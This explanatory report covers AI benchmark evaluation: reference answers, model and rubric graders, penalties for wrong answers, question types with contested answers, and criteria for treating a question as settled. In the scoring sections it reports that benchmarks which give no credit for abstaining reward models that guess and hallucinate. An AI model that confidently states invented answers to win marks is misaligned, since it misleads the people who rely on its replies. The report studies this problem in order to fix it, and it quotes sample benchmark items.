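# Settled and Contested Questions in AI Evaluation: When a Reference Answer Can Be Trusted, and What to Do When It Cannot

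## What is a reference answer, and how is an AI system scored against one?

AI evaluation is the practice of measuring what an AI system can do, usually by asking it questions and marking the replies. Most systems tested today are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and write answers to written prompts. A *reference answer* is the answer that the evaluator treats as correct and compares the system's reply with. The reference answers for a whole test make up its *answer key*, and a set of questions together with a rule for scoring the replies is a *benchmark*. *BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, adds the condition that a community of researchers has adopted the test as a shared way of comparing methods. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and policymakers have begun to rely on them too.

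### One question, from draft to score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built. The firm still runs a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). One of the questions is about coal coke, a fuel made by baking coal.

An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 generated the coke question and others from authoritative publications, then rewrote or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the output of a copper mine. It kept the coke question, which asks for the higher heating value of coke from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Because the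 question specifies the unit, the precision and the type of coal, only one number fits, and the reference answer is 24.8.

The model under test then receives the question, without web search or other tools, and is instructed to give only the answer and to admit not knowing rather than get it wrong. A second model compares the reply with the reference answer and assigns one of four grades. "24.8" is correct. "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough. "28.0 million Btu per short ton" is incorrect. If the model replies that it cannot be certain without checking a table, the question counts as not attempted.

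Last comes the averaging. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model got right. Jackson and colleagues prefer a headline number that also subtracts the errors:

$$\text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

Here $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ count the correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right gets zero.

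*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and that the method of combining attempts changes what the score measures. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 30% of independent attempts. Its expected score on that question is 0.30 if the evaluator averages the attempts, 0.83 if one success in five is enough, and 0.16 if at least three of the five must be right.

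### Ground truth and the record of it

A reference answer is somebody's record of the *ground truth*, which is what is actually the case. Coke varies from batch to batch, so 24.8 must be a conventional figure that someone measured, rounded and published, and that the question-writing agent then copied. The grader has only the copied "24.8", with no access to the fuel or the publication. If the agent had copied the figure wrongly, as happens in real answer keys, every model that gave the right figure would have lost the point.

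A reply can also differ from the reference answer when neither is wrong. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate the replies of ten models to 62 questions. The raters used a five-point scale to judge how faithfully each reply preserved the content of a reference answer that at least two experts had checked. Eight of the ten models scored 78% to 81% of the maximum possible deviation. These figures are not error rates, and Aledhari and colleagues warn against reading them that way, because an open-ended question can have several valid answers and a good reply may differ from the one the experts approved. The ratings measure agreement with the reference answer, which is evidence of truth only to the extent that the reference answer is correct and allows for other correct answers.

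### Exact match, model graders and rubrics

Under *exact match*, a program checks whether the reply is the same string of characters as the reference answer. This suits tests whose answers come from a fixed set, such as multiple-choice tests and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest often reused as a benchmark, in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Exact match takes little computation and always gives the same score to the same reply. But each answer needs one agreed form, and the question must get the model to answer in that form. Otherwise "San Francisco" is marked wrong when the reference answer is "San Francisco, California". *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes string matching as brittle in this way.

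A *model grader* is an AI model that reads the reply next to the reference answer and decides whether they mean the same thing. It can handle paraphrase, but someone has to decide how much deviation to allow. Those decisions affect the score, so understanding a score requires reading the grading instructions as well as the reference answers. Jackson and colleagues, for example, tell the grader to accept misspelt names and "San Francisco" without the state, but to reject "1.5" when the reference answer is software version 1.5.0. Their instructions are not wholly consistent. In the worked examples, "100.2 million" is correct against a reference answer of "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct against 28, and a height of "1.75" is accepted when the reference answer is 1.73 m.

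Graders also make mistakes, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to check a grader's marks against human judgements on a representative sample. Jackson and colleagues compared four graders with manual marking and kept the one that agreed with it most.

Some replies are too long or too varied to be judged against a short reference answer. The evaluator can then write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model uses to mark the reply. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians. The rubric serves as the answer key, and it consists of expert decisions about what a good reply must contain. A reply can therefore meet every criterion and still include a falsehood that the experts did not think to cover. Artificial Analysis ran into this problem in a benchmark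 of legal work, and now gives no credit to a document that contains a material fabrication, however well it scores on the rubric.

Dev and colleagues tested five ways of setting up a model to grade with a rubric, using four benchmarks that experts had already scored. The simplest, a single prompt containing the whole rubric, did best. It cut the average gap from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders, while splitting the rubric into separate criteria did worse. In several cases the simple grader matched or beat non-expert humans at less than a thousandth of the cost, but the human comparison was a small pilot. Dev and colleagues still urge benchmark developers to validate their graders against domain experts.

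The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated scoring draws evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can easily score, and away from what they set out to measure.

### What "I don't know" is worth

Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Abstaining earns nothing and errors cost nothing. A guess with a 20% chance of being right is therefore worth

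$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$$

points on average, against zero for "I don't know". Any guess with any chance at all beats silence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a large part of why models go on producing hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods that they state with confidence. Of ten popular benchmarks that they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, and even there an honest "I don't know" might score below a fair answer with an invention in it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same flaw in four older benchmarks that have long dominated public rankings.

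The classic remedy is a penalty for errors, which many school and university entrance exams have used. Its size follows from a short calculation. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-L$. A model that has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - (1 - p)L$$

from answering. This is above zero, and answering beats abstaining, exactly when $p/(1-p) > L$. Suppose the evaluator wants the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$. The break-even point then has to fall at $p = t$, which gives

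$$L = \frac{t}{1 - t}.$$

For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2.) At 75% confidence, the expected score for answering is $0.75 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0$, the same as for abstaining. At 80% it is 0.2, so the model should answer. The 20% guess, worth 0.2 under ordinary marking, now loses 2.2 points on average. An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 75% credit for abstaining and none for an error.

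The choice of penalty can greatly change how models compare. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last two columns below show the models' scores per hundred questions under penalties of 1 and 3.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
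| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, despite being wrong three times out of four, but far lower under either penalty. The recalculation is a little unfair to both models, since neither was told about a penalty. To fix this, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and abstain when there is one. Once the prompts stated the rule, the GPT-5 model that had abstained so often also became the more accurate of the two.

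The arithmetic is not in dispute, but the causal claim, that this kind of marking makes hallucination persist, is harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025, asking each model twice and abstaining if the two answers disagreed. Errors fell on every model, but so did accuracy. A developer who wants high accuracy therefore has a reason to leave the safeguard out, but this doesn't show that developers have left out such safeguards for that reason. The link between marking and hallucination is most direct when a benchmark is also used for training. As *The Missing "I Don't Know"* notes, a model trained on arithmetic problems and rewarded only for a matching number gets nothing for declining to answer.

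Penalizing wrong answers can place a model that answers nothing above most others. When AA-Omniscience appeared in 2025, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36. Models have since improved a great deal, and Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the revised version with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis. Those figures imply that even the leading model gives wrong answers (about 12% of questions) more often than it abstains or answers partially (about 9%).

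The right value of $t$ depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does little harm, while inventing the capacity limit of a lift could do a lot.

### Six example questions

The answer key for the coke question is easy to write, because an evaluator only has to put down 24.8. Other questions are harder to write a key for.

The reference answer to "Is 91 a prime number?" is "no", because 91 = 7 × 13. Exact match is enough to score a response, and the reference answer will never need revising. The only complication is that a random guess is right half the time, which is a reason to penalise errors.

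The correct answer to "What identification must a voter in the UK show?" depends on the election, the part of the country and the law at the time. A reference answer that is correct for one voter can mislead another, so the question has to specify the circumstances or the answer key has to include several answers.

Suppose a test asks whether a famous mathematical conjecture is still open, and the answer key says "yes". Once someone proves the conjecture, the key is wrong, and an up-to-date model that correctly answers "no" loses a point. If the test instead asks whether the conjecture is true, "nobody knows" is an accurate answer until there is a proof, but a grader could easily treat it like "I don't know" and count the question as not attempted.

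The question "What is this skin lesion?" has a ground truth, because the patient has a particular condition. But two dermatologists looking at the same photograph may name different conditions, so an answer key with one diagnosis may contain only one doctor's opinion.

For a question like "Is this remark offensive?", the evaluator would normally turn to raters, people who label or score items for an evaluation. Some will say yes and some no, and they may disagree even though none of them has misread the remark or misunderstood the word "offensive". If the answer key keeps only the majority's label, every other answer counts as an error.

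Two people can agree on every fact about how euthanasia laws work and still disagree about whether euthanasia should be legal, because one gives more weight to a patient's choice and the other to protecting vulnerable people. An evaluator who writes "yes" or "no" as the reference answer has taken a side. However, an evaluator can write a dated reference answer to the question of which countries permit euthanasia today.

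## Which kinds of question lack a single lasting answer?

Two well-informed people can answer the same question differently for several reasons, and the reason determines what an evaluator can put in the answer key. The table sorts questions by that reason, including the six example questions. The question about the conjecture appears in both its forms.

| Kind of question | Why two informed people might answer differently | Example |
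|---|---|---|
| Settled | One of them has made a mistake | Is 91 a prime number? |
| Context-dependent | They filled in an unstated detail differently, such as the place or the intended meaning | What identification must a voter in the UK show? |
| Time-dependent | They are answering as of different dates | Is this conjecture still open? |
| Disputed | They read the evidence differently or trust different experts | What is this skin lesion? |
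| Judgement | They apply the same concept with different experience or thresholds, and neither is mistaken | Is this remark offensive? |
| Value | They weigh values differently | Should euthanasia be legal? |
| Unresolved | Nobody knows the answer yet, so both are guessing | Is this conjecture true? |

Asking what would end the disagreement helps to tell similar kinds of question apart. Stating the place or date is enough to settle a context-dependent or time-dependent question. A biopsy might settle the disagreement about the lesion, but more facts may not settle one about euthanasia. Experts on a disputed question think they have the answer, while experts on an unresolved one agree that nobody does.

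### How researchers arrived at these categories

Ambiguous questions can have several correct answers, although early question-answering benchmarks assumed that each question had one. In NQ-Open, a widely used set of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, five annotators answered each test question, and the answers of any two matched only 49.2% of the time. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of this disagreement to ambiguity. Workers looked for every plausible answer to 14,042 NQ-Open questions and wrote a clearer version of the question for each answer. They split "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" into one question about the London premiere (4 November 2001) and another about the general release (16 November). Over half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers, and often the second reading became apparent only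 after some research.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) defines an ambiguous question as one with several interpretations that lead to different answers. An evaluator can therefore ignore a second reading that leaves the answer unchanged. Researchers still rewrite ambiguous questions into versions with a single reading. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) uses 2,460 such versions of 575 ambiguous questions, about 4.3 for each.

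A clearly worded question can still have different answers depending on where or when it is asked. Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, called a question context-dependent if its answer differs between at least two places or two dates. For example, the first COVID-19 vaccine that "our government" authorized was Pfizer's in the United States and AstraZeneca's in South Korea. Roughly 16.5% of NQ-Open questions depended on place or date. Questions that depended on place were scarce in existing datasets because earlier annotators could not agree which place to assume and often rejected them, so Zhang and Choi made their own by deleting place names from other questions.

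Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, sorted the 600 questions of their FreshQA benchmark into four classes:

- *Never-changing*: which breed of dog Elizabeth II was famous for keeping.
- *Slow-changing*, over several years: how many vehicle models Tesla offers.
- *Fast-changing*, within a year or less: Brad Pitt's most recent film.
- *False-premise*: in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play.

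A false premise does not need its own row in the table above, because the correction is usually a settled fact.

We can learn little about contested questions from these datasets, partly because their makers removed such questions. Zhang and Choi discarded the 11% on which their annotators split or mostly answered "maybe", and Vu and colleagues removed "controversial" ones. Disagreement was harder to avoid in research on labelling, where people mark texts as, for instance, offensive or not. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) traces how the list of causes grew. In 2021 Basile and colleagues named three: the rater's opinions, the difficulty of the text, and changes in the rater's state of mind over time. Uma and colleagues added rater error and imprecise labelling schemes. By 2023 Sandri and colleagues had listed 13 causes of disagreement about offensive language, in four groups: sloppy annotation,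 ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that most of these lists were made for one domain and don't transfer neatly to others.

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where information is missing, from "polyphony", where several perspectives are valid. Whether a remark containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which a reader may not know, so this is a context-dependent question in the table's terms. The meaning of "I hate boomers" is clear, but people still disagree about whether it is hate speech, which makes it a judgement question.

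*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) covers factual and contested questions in a single scheme for AI systems that answer from web searches. Experts labelled 458 searches according to whether the results agreed, complemented each other, expressed conflicting opinions or research findings, differed because some were out of date, or included misinformation. To tell complementary answers from conflicting ones, they asked whether one person could plausibly accept them all. The scheme puts "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" in the same class as "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?". This report treats the first as a value question and the second as a disputed one, because a good enough trial could show whether paracetamol works.

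Benchmarks use unresolved questions in two ways. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes questions with no known answer among six scenarios in which a model should abstain. *UQ* (2025) tests models on unsolved questions in the hope of a solution, and its grading prompt rejects a reply that merely states that the problem is open. An honest reply that the answer is unknown therefore passes *AbstentionBench* but fails *UQ*.

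### Disagreement about what a benchmark measures

People who agree on every answer in a benchmark can still disagree about what its task means or how the benchmark measures it. Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, call these disagreements over *conceptualization* and *operationalization*, respectively. A disagreement of the first kind arose over natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither. The makers of the MNLI benchmark thought the task required handling many genres of text, and faulted an earlier benchmark for using only one. A disagreement of the second kind arises when two researchers agree that a translation score should track human opinion but disagree about whether a particular formula does so.

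Subramonian and colleagues asked 46 practitioners to rate, from 1 to 6, how clearly and consistently the field defines eight language tasks. The averages ranged from 3.93 for natural language inference to 5.26 for machine translation. Most respondents were academics. The survey recorded their impressions rather than comparing their definitions, so it is better evidence that people find the tasks vague than of how much their definitions differ. If two teams mean different things by "offensive", hiring more raters will not make their benchmarks agree.

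### Splitting a question that belongs to several kinds

The categories overlap because they describe reasons for disagreement, and one question can have several. The question about UK voters is both time-dependent and context-dependent. When Min and colleagues sorted 100 questions by type of ambiguity, 13 involved time, and the shares of the six types added up to 121% because some questions had more than one type. Khurana and colleagues give the example "Wow, they are such a great community", which may be sarcastic. Readers who agree that it is may still disagree about how serious the insult is.

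Questions can also move from one category to another. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise when Vu and colleagues wrote it, but would become fast-changing if he remarried. The answer to whether Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* is in the US public domain changed from no to yes in 2023, and Vu and colleagues now class that question as never-changing.

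Some questions combine several questions. "Is this drug safe in pregnancy?" has no reference answer until someone names the drug. If it is paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US, often sold as Tylenol), an evaluator can write at least four test items from this question.

**A settled item** can be about what a particular study found. *Paracetamol in pregnancy: Navigating clinical uncertainty* describes a 2024 Swedish study of 2.48 million children. Of those exposed to the drug before birth, 1.42% had an autism diagnosis, against 1.33% of the others. The difference disappeared among siblings with the same mother, where the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of diagnosis, was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). The answer to "Did the 2024 Swedish study find a link with autism when it compared siblings?" is therefore "no", and will remain "no" even if later research overturns the study's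 conclusion.

**A time-dependent item** can ask what a named body advises. In September 2025, President Donald Trump advised pregnant women against taking Tylenol, citing a risk of autism. In June 2026, the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine, a US medical society, affirmed the drug as the "first-line" treatment for pain and fever, according to The Highland County Press in *New medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy*. A question about "the official advice" would leave both the adviser and the date open, while "What did the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine recommend in June 2026?" specifies both.

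Researchers disagree about whether taking paracetamol during pregnancy causes autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children. Much of the argument concerns sibling comparisons, which remove the influence of family circumstances and much of the influence of genes, either of which could create a false link. *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Uncertain Evidence, Certain Consequences* describes several objections. The method relies on siblings whose exposure to the drug differed, which leaves fewer informative cases, and it can hide a real effect if part of the biological mechanism runs in families. Also, only about 7.5% of women in the Swedish records were listed as taking the drug, compared with about 50% in other studies, so many users were probably counted as unexposed. However, more than 31,000 children remained in the sibling analysis.

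The evidence has since moved towards "no". *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (Cunningham, 2026) reported another sibling study that found no link. In October, *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen* (Dolan, 2026) described a review that found little evidence of causation. The associations shrank when the reviewers focused on the best studies, though some analyses still found small associations. A fair reference answer would give this balance of evidence and its date.

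**The value item** is about how much uncertain risk to a child is worth accepting to relieve the mother's pain. The studies can help estimate the risk, but they can't settle whether it is worth taking.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a similar separation on drug labels in 2015, when it dropped the single letter (A, B, C, D or X) that summed up a drug's risk in pregnancy. The American Academy of Family Physicians says in *FDA Implements New Labeling for Medications Used During Pregnancy and Lactation* that clinicians often misread the letters as a grading system. The new labels have separate subsections for a risk summary, clinical considerations and data, according to The Carlat Report, a psychiatry newsletter. The FDA's *Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Final Rule* also requires manufacturers to update a label when its information goes out of date.

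### Separating disagreement from error

A careless rater or a badly worded item can produce the same split votes as a real difference of opinion. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) identifies five problems, each with its own remedy. If raters ignored the instructions, the team collecting the labels can retrain them. If the instructions were vague, the team should rewrite them. If an item lacks necessary information, as a blurred photograph of a lesion might, the team has to reprocess or drop it. Some labels depend on the rater's values and beliefs, so the team has to decide what it wants to record. Some raters are unsuitable, such as an AI model supplying labels that are supposed to express human preferences.

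Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all low agreement between raters as error, rejected the work and refused to pay for it. But if the instructions were vague, new raters will disagree too. Error may also explain only a minority of disagreements. In two datasets of human preferences between AI replies, over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that error alone accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

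One way to find the errors is to go back to the raters. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people labeled 500 sentence pairs for natural language inference and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same people saw all the reasons, without names, and judged whether each made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still stood by their reason. After errors were removed, 749 of the 878 labels remained, and agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pairs still had one and a half labels each on average, though they came from a set known for disagreement.

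Faults in the item need a different check. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, 2025) lists ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as marking "4.00" wrong when the key is "4". Statistical flags helped experts find such items with up to 84% precision. Ambiguity is a fault in an exam question meant to have one meaning, but in a benchmark of real searches it may be part of what the evaluator wants to test.

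### Where the classification breaks down

Whether a label is an error or a difference of opinion can even depend on who judges it. In one of Weber-Genzel and colleagues' items, a newspaper insert might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the raters had to say whether it can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction and later withdrew the label as an error, but two of the other three accepted the rater's original reasoning, which made the label valid by majority.

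Whether a question is context-dependent or disputed can depend on research that nobody has done yet. Cattan and colleagues treat "Is public transportation faster than driving in cities?" as having compatible answers, because the answer depends on the city. They class "Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes?" as a conflict, but if fasting turns out to help some patients and harm others, that question is context-dependent too. People can also agree that a question is ambiguous but disagree about which readings are valid, as all three annotators did for one question described in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021).

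Judgement and value questions also overlap. Someone who thinks that mocking a religion is never offensive may be applying a political principle as much as their understanding of the word "offensive". Harvey and colleagues' category of subjectivity covers both kinds of question.

AI models cannot yet reliably sort questions into these types. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 406 of Cattan and colleagues' searches. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the right type 70.0% of the time. Eleven cheaper models built for classification scored between 50.0% and 67.0%. When one of these had to work through a series of yes-or-no questions, it classified 89 of 102 contested searches as having compatible answers. Such mistakes matter because, in Cattan and colleagues' work, telling a model the correct type raised the share of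 suitable replies by about 24 percentage points.

The line between settled and disputed questions is the hardest to draw, and AI developers also have to draw it in their own rules for models. A question is not disputed just because one expert dissents, and an answer key that treats it as disputed creates *false balance* by presenting the sides as though they had comparable support. But the evidence on paracetamol has shifted study by study, with no obvious date on which an evaluator should have reclassified the question.

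## By what standard does a question count as settled?

An evaluator who calls a question settled gives it one reference answer and marks down a model that presents it as open. Whether that is fair depends on what "settled" means. Teachers similarly choose between teaching a claim as known and setting out the rival views and letting pupils decide. Philosophers of education have argued since the 1970s about how a teacher should choose, and an evaluator can borrow three of their criteria.

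### Three criteria from the philosophy of education

Under the *epistemic criterion*, a question is open only if people can hold contrary views on it without defying reason. Robert Dearden proposed this test in *Controversial Issues and the Curriculum* (1981). Dearden used "reason" to mean the public knowledge and standards of proof available at a given time, so a question can be settled in one decade and open in the next. In 1980, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later traced most ulcers to a bacterium. A teacher who taught the acid theory in 1980 was wrong but had not defied reason.

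Michael Hand defends the criterion in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008) by arguing that education is mainly meant to make people rational, which includes believing things because the evidence supports them. A teacher therefore fails pupils by presenting a proven claim as open or an open question as closed.

Under the *behavioural criterion*, a question is open if people in fact disagree about it. Charles Bailey proposed a version in 1975. Applying it requires only a way to find out what people think, not expertise. In *The Political Classroom* (2015), Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy use a related but narrower criterion, looking for policy questions that are being debated in courts, legislatures and election campaigns. Pupils will one day vote on such questions, so they have good reason to practise discussing them.

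Under the *political criterion*, a moral question is open if the public values of a liberal democracy do not settle it. Public values are principles that citizens of different religions and philosophies can share, such as equal basic rights and freedom of conscience. The criterion draws heavily on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. Supporters of the criterion think that a state school should not use its authority to promote a moral outlook that reasonable citizens reject.

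| Question | Epistemic criterion | Behavioural criterion | Political criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the Earth? | Settled | Open if any dissent counts, settled if dissent has to be widespread | No verdict, because values are not at issue |
| What caused recent warming? | Settled: mainly human activity | Open wherever many people doubt it | No verdict, for the same reason |
| Should euthanasia be legal? | Open, unless one side has a decisive argument | Open | Open |

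The verdicts differ most on global warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, estimated in 2021 that human activity had warmed the planet's surface by about 1.07°C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, and that natural causes had contributed between −0.1°C and +0.1°C. Someone who blames the sun has to reject a great deal of evidence, but many people do blame it or doubt the warming, so the question counts as contested under the behavioural criterion.

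The question of euthanasia is open under all three criteria, but different things would settle it. Under the behavioural criterion, it would be settled in a country if almost everyone there came to support legal euthanasia. Under the epistemic criterion, it would stay open until someone produced an argument that opponents could not reasonably reject.

The epistemic and political criteria can also conflict on moral questions. Hand has argued that schools should teach as settled that homosexuality is morally acceptable, because the arguments against it fail. Under the political criterion, public values settle that gay people have equal rights, but not whether a religion that disapproves of gay relationships is mistaken. An evaluator would therefore have a reference answer to both questions in Hand's view, but only to the first under the political criterion.

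### Who judges the evidence?

The epistemic criterion requires evaluators to judge the evidence themselves. They are rarely experts in everything they test, and they can easily mistake their own opinion for the only reasonable one.

But an evaluator who writes any answer key already judges evidence. Even the figure of 24.8 for coal coke rests on a decision to trust one publication. The behavioural criterion also requires judgement, because someone has to decide how many dissenters make a question open and whether their knowledge of the subject matters. If one dissenter is enough, the shape of the Earth is an open question, because some people believe it is flat. An evaluator who sets a higher threshold, such as a tenth of the population, has to justify it.

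On factual questions the evaluator can also defer to experts. This reply is weaker for moral questions, where no group of experts has a comparable record of being proved right and philosophers dispute whether argument can establish an answer at all. An evaluator who finds one argument about euthanasia decisive could use the epistemic criterion to declare the matter closed. The political criterion guards against that, at least in a society that agrees on its public values, but a model with users in a hundred countries serves more than one society. The criterion also depends on how people understand those values, and many citizens of the early United States saw no conflict between liberty and slavery. Its supporters can answer that those citizens misread their own principles, but this again relies on someone's judgement of an argument.

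No criterion gives an exact date when a question like the one about paracetamol becomes settled, but evaluators who use the epistemic criterion are at least looking at the right thing, the evidence. President Trump's warning against Tylenol gave people a new reason to disagree but added no data, so these evaluators would have kept following the studies.

### Manufactured doubt and false balance

A worse problem with the behavioural criterion is that people can create disagreement on purpose. In January 1954, American tobacco companies used an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", to tell readers of more than 400 newspapers that the authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer. An executive at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, described the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) traces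 how a few of the scientists who had worked with the industry later disputed the human cause of global warming.

The companies only had to make the question look open, not win the argument, because a teacher or journalist who applied the behavioural criterion would then present both sides. Hess and McAvoy's test of whether a policy question is live in courts and legislatures rules out flat-Earth claims, but it protects less against a well-funded campaign, which can reach legislatures too. The test works better for questions about what to do than for questions about what is true.

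A professional habit of fairness can also produce false balance, without any campaign. *Balance as Bias* (Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, 2004) sampled 636 articles about global warming from four leading US newspapers, published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes explained it. A reader of those articles could reasonably have concluded that scientists were evenly split. A grader that awards marks for "presenting both sides" would reward the same fault in a model.

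The phrase "manufactured doubt" can also be used to dismiss honest dissent. Marshall and Warren were dissenters too, distinguished by evidence that other doctors could check, including cultures of the bacterium and trials in which antibiotics cured ulcers. A tobacco company's funding is a reason to examine a study more closely, but it doesn't show that the study is wrong.

### When expert agreement is good evidence

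Deferring to experts works only if their agreement reflects the evidence. Experts can also agree because they trained together, share a funder, or copied the same mistake. Boaz Miller, in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), proposed three conditions under which shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus: several lines of evidence support the same conclusion, the experts come from varied backgrounds, and they share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms.

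A short calculation shows why separate lines of evidence matter. Suppose a study supports a claim 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One favourable study multiplies the odds that the claim is true by $0.8/0.2 = 4$. Starting from even odds, three favourable studies with independent errors give

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64 \text{ to } 1,$$

or a probability of about 98%. If all three studies relied on the same data and would make the same mistakes, they would count as one study, and the odds would be 4 to 1, or 80%. Counting papers or experts does not distinguish the two cases.

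The claim that humans are causing global warming meets this condition well. Satellite measurements show no rise in the sun's output that could explain the warming. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed, as physicists expect from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun. The mix of carbon isotopes in the air has shifted in the direction expected from burning fossil fuels. These measurements use different instruments, and an error in one would not produce the others.

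The evidence that paracetamol in pregnancy is safe for the child's brain is less varied. Much of it comes from sibling comparisons, and if that method hides a real effect, as its critics suspect, several sibling studies could share the error. Each new sibling study still adds evidence, especially if it records drug use more reliably, but less than its sample size suggests.

Diversity among experts matters because people with different interests and assumptions are less likely to overlook the same flaw. Agreement among scientists in industry, in universities and in rival countries is hard to explain by a shared interest. Without shared standards, though, experts might agree only in words, which settles less than it seems to. Two doctors who both call a drug "safe", for example, may have different levels of risk in mind.

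The behavioural criterion defines a settled question as one on which people or models agree, while the epistemic criterion treats agreement only as a sign that a question is settled. How much they agree, and what the agreement figures can show, are separate issues from the choice of criterion.

### Concepts that people contest

Sometimes the facts are clear and the dispute is over a word in the question. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, have no use that all sides could accept as standard. They are terms of praise for a complex achievement, and people rank its parts differently. Gallie compared them to a sport in which the team that plays best is champion, but there is no agreed way of scoring. Supporters of a fast team and supporters of a skilful team would keep arguing about which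 team is champion, even though both sides understood the word.

Two people can agree about a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares most about majority rule and the other about minority rights. An evaluator can get a settled question by stating a definition, for instance by asking whether the last election changed the governing party. But that is a different question, and a model that answers the original one using another defensible definition has not made a mistake.

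For some disputed words, an evaluator can rely on an official definition. Astronomers disagreed about what counts as a planet, and in 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that excluded Pluto. Some still object, but an evaluator can ask how the Union classifies Pluto and date the reference answer. No organisation has similar authority over "democracy" or "art".

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

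AI developers mix the criteria in their own rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI gives different default instructions for three kinds of question:

- On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support.
- On a matter of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it should chat and respect the user's preference.
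- On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a stance.

OpenAI makes an exception to the rule on moral questions for fundamental human rights violations. If asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly state that these are wrong.

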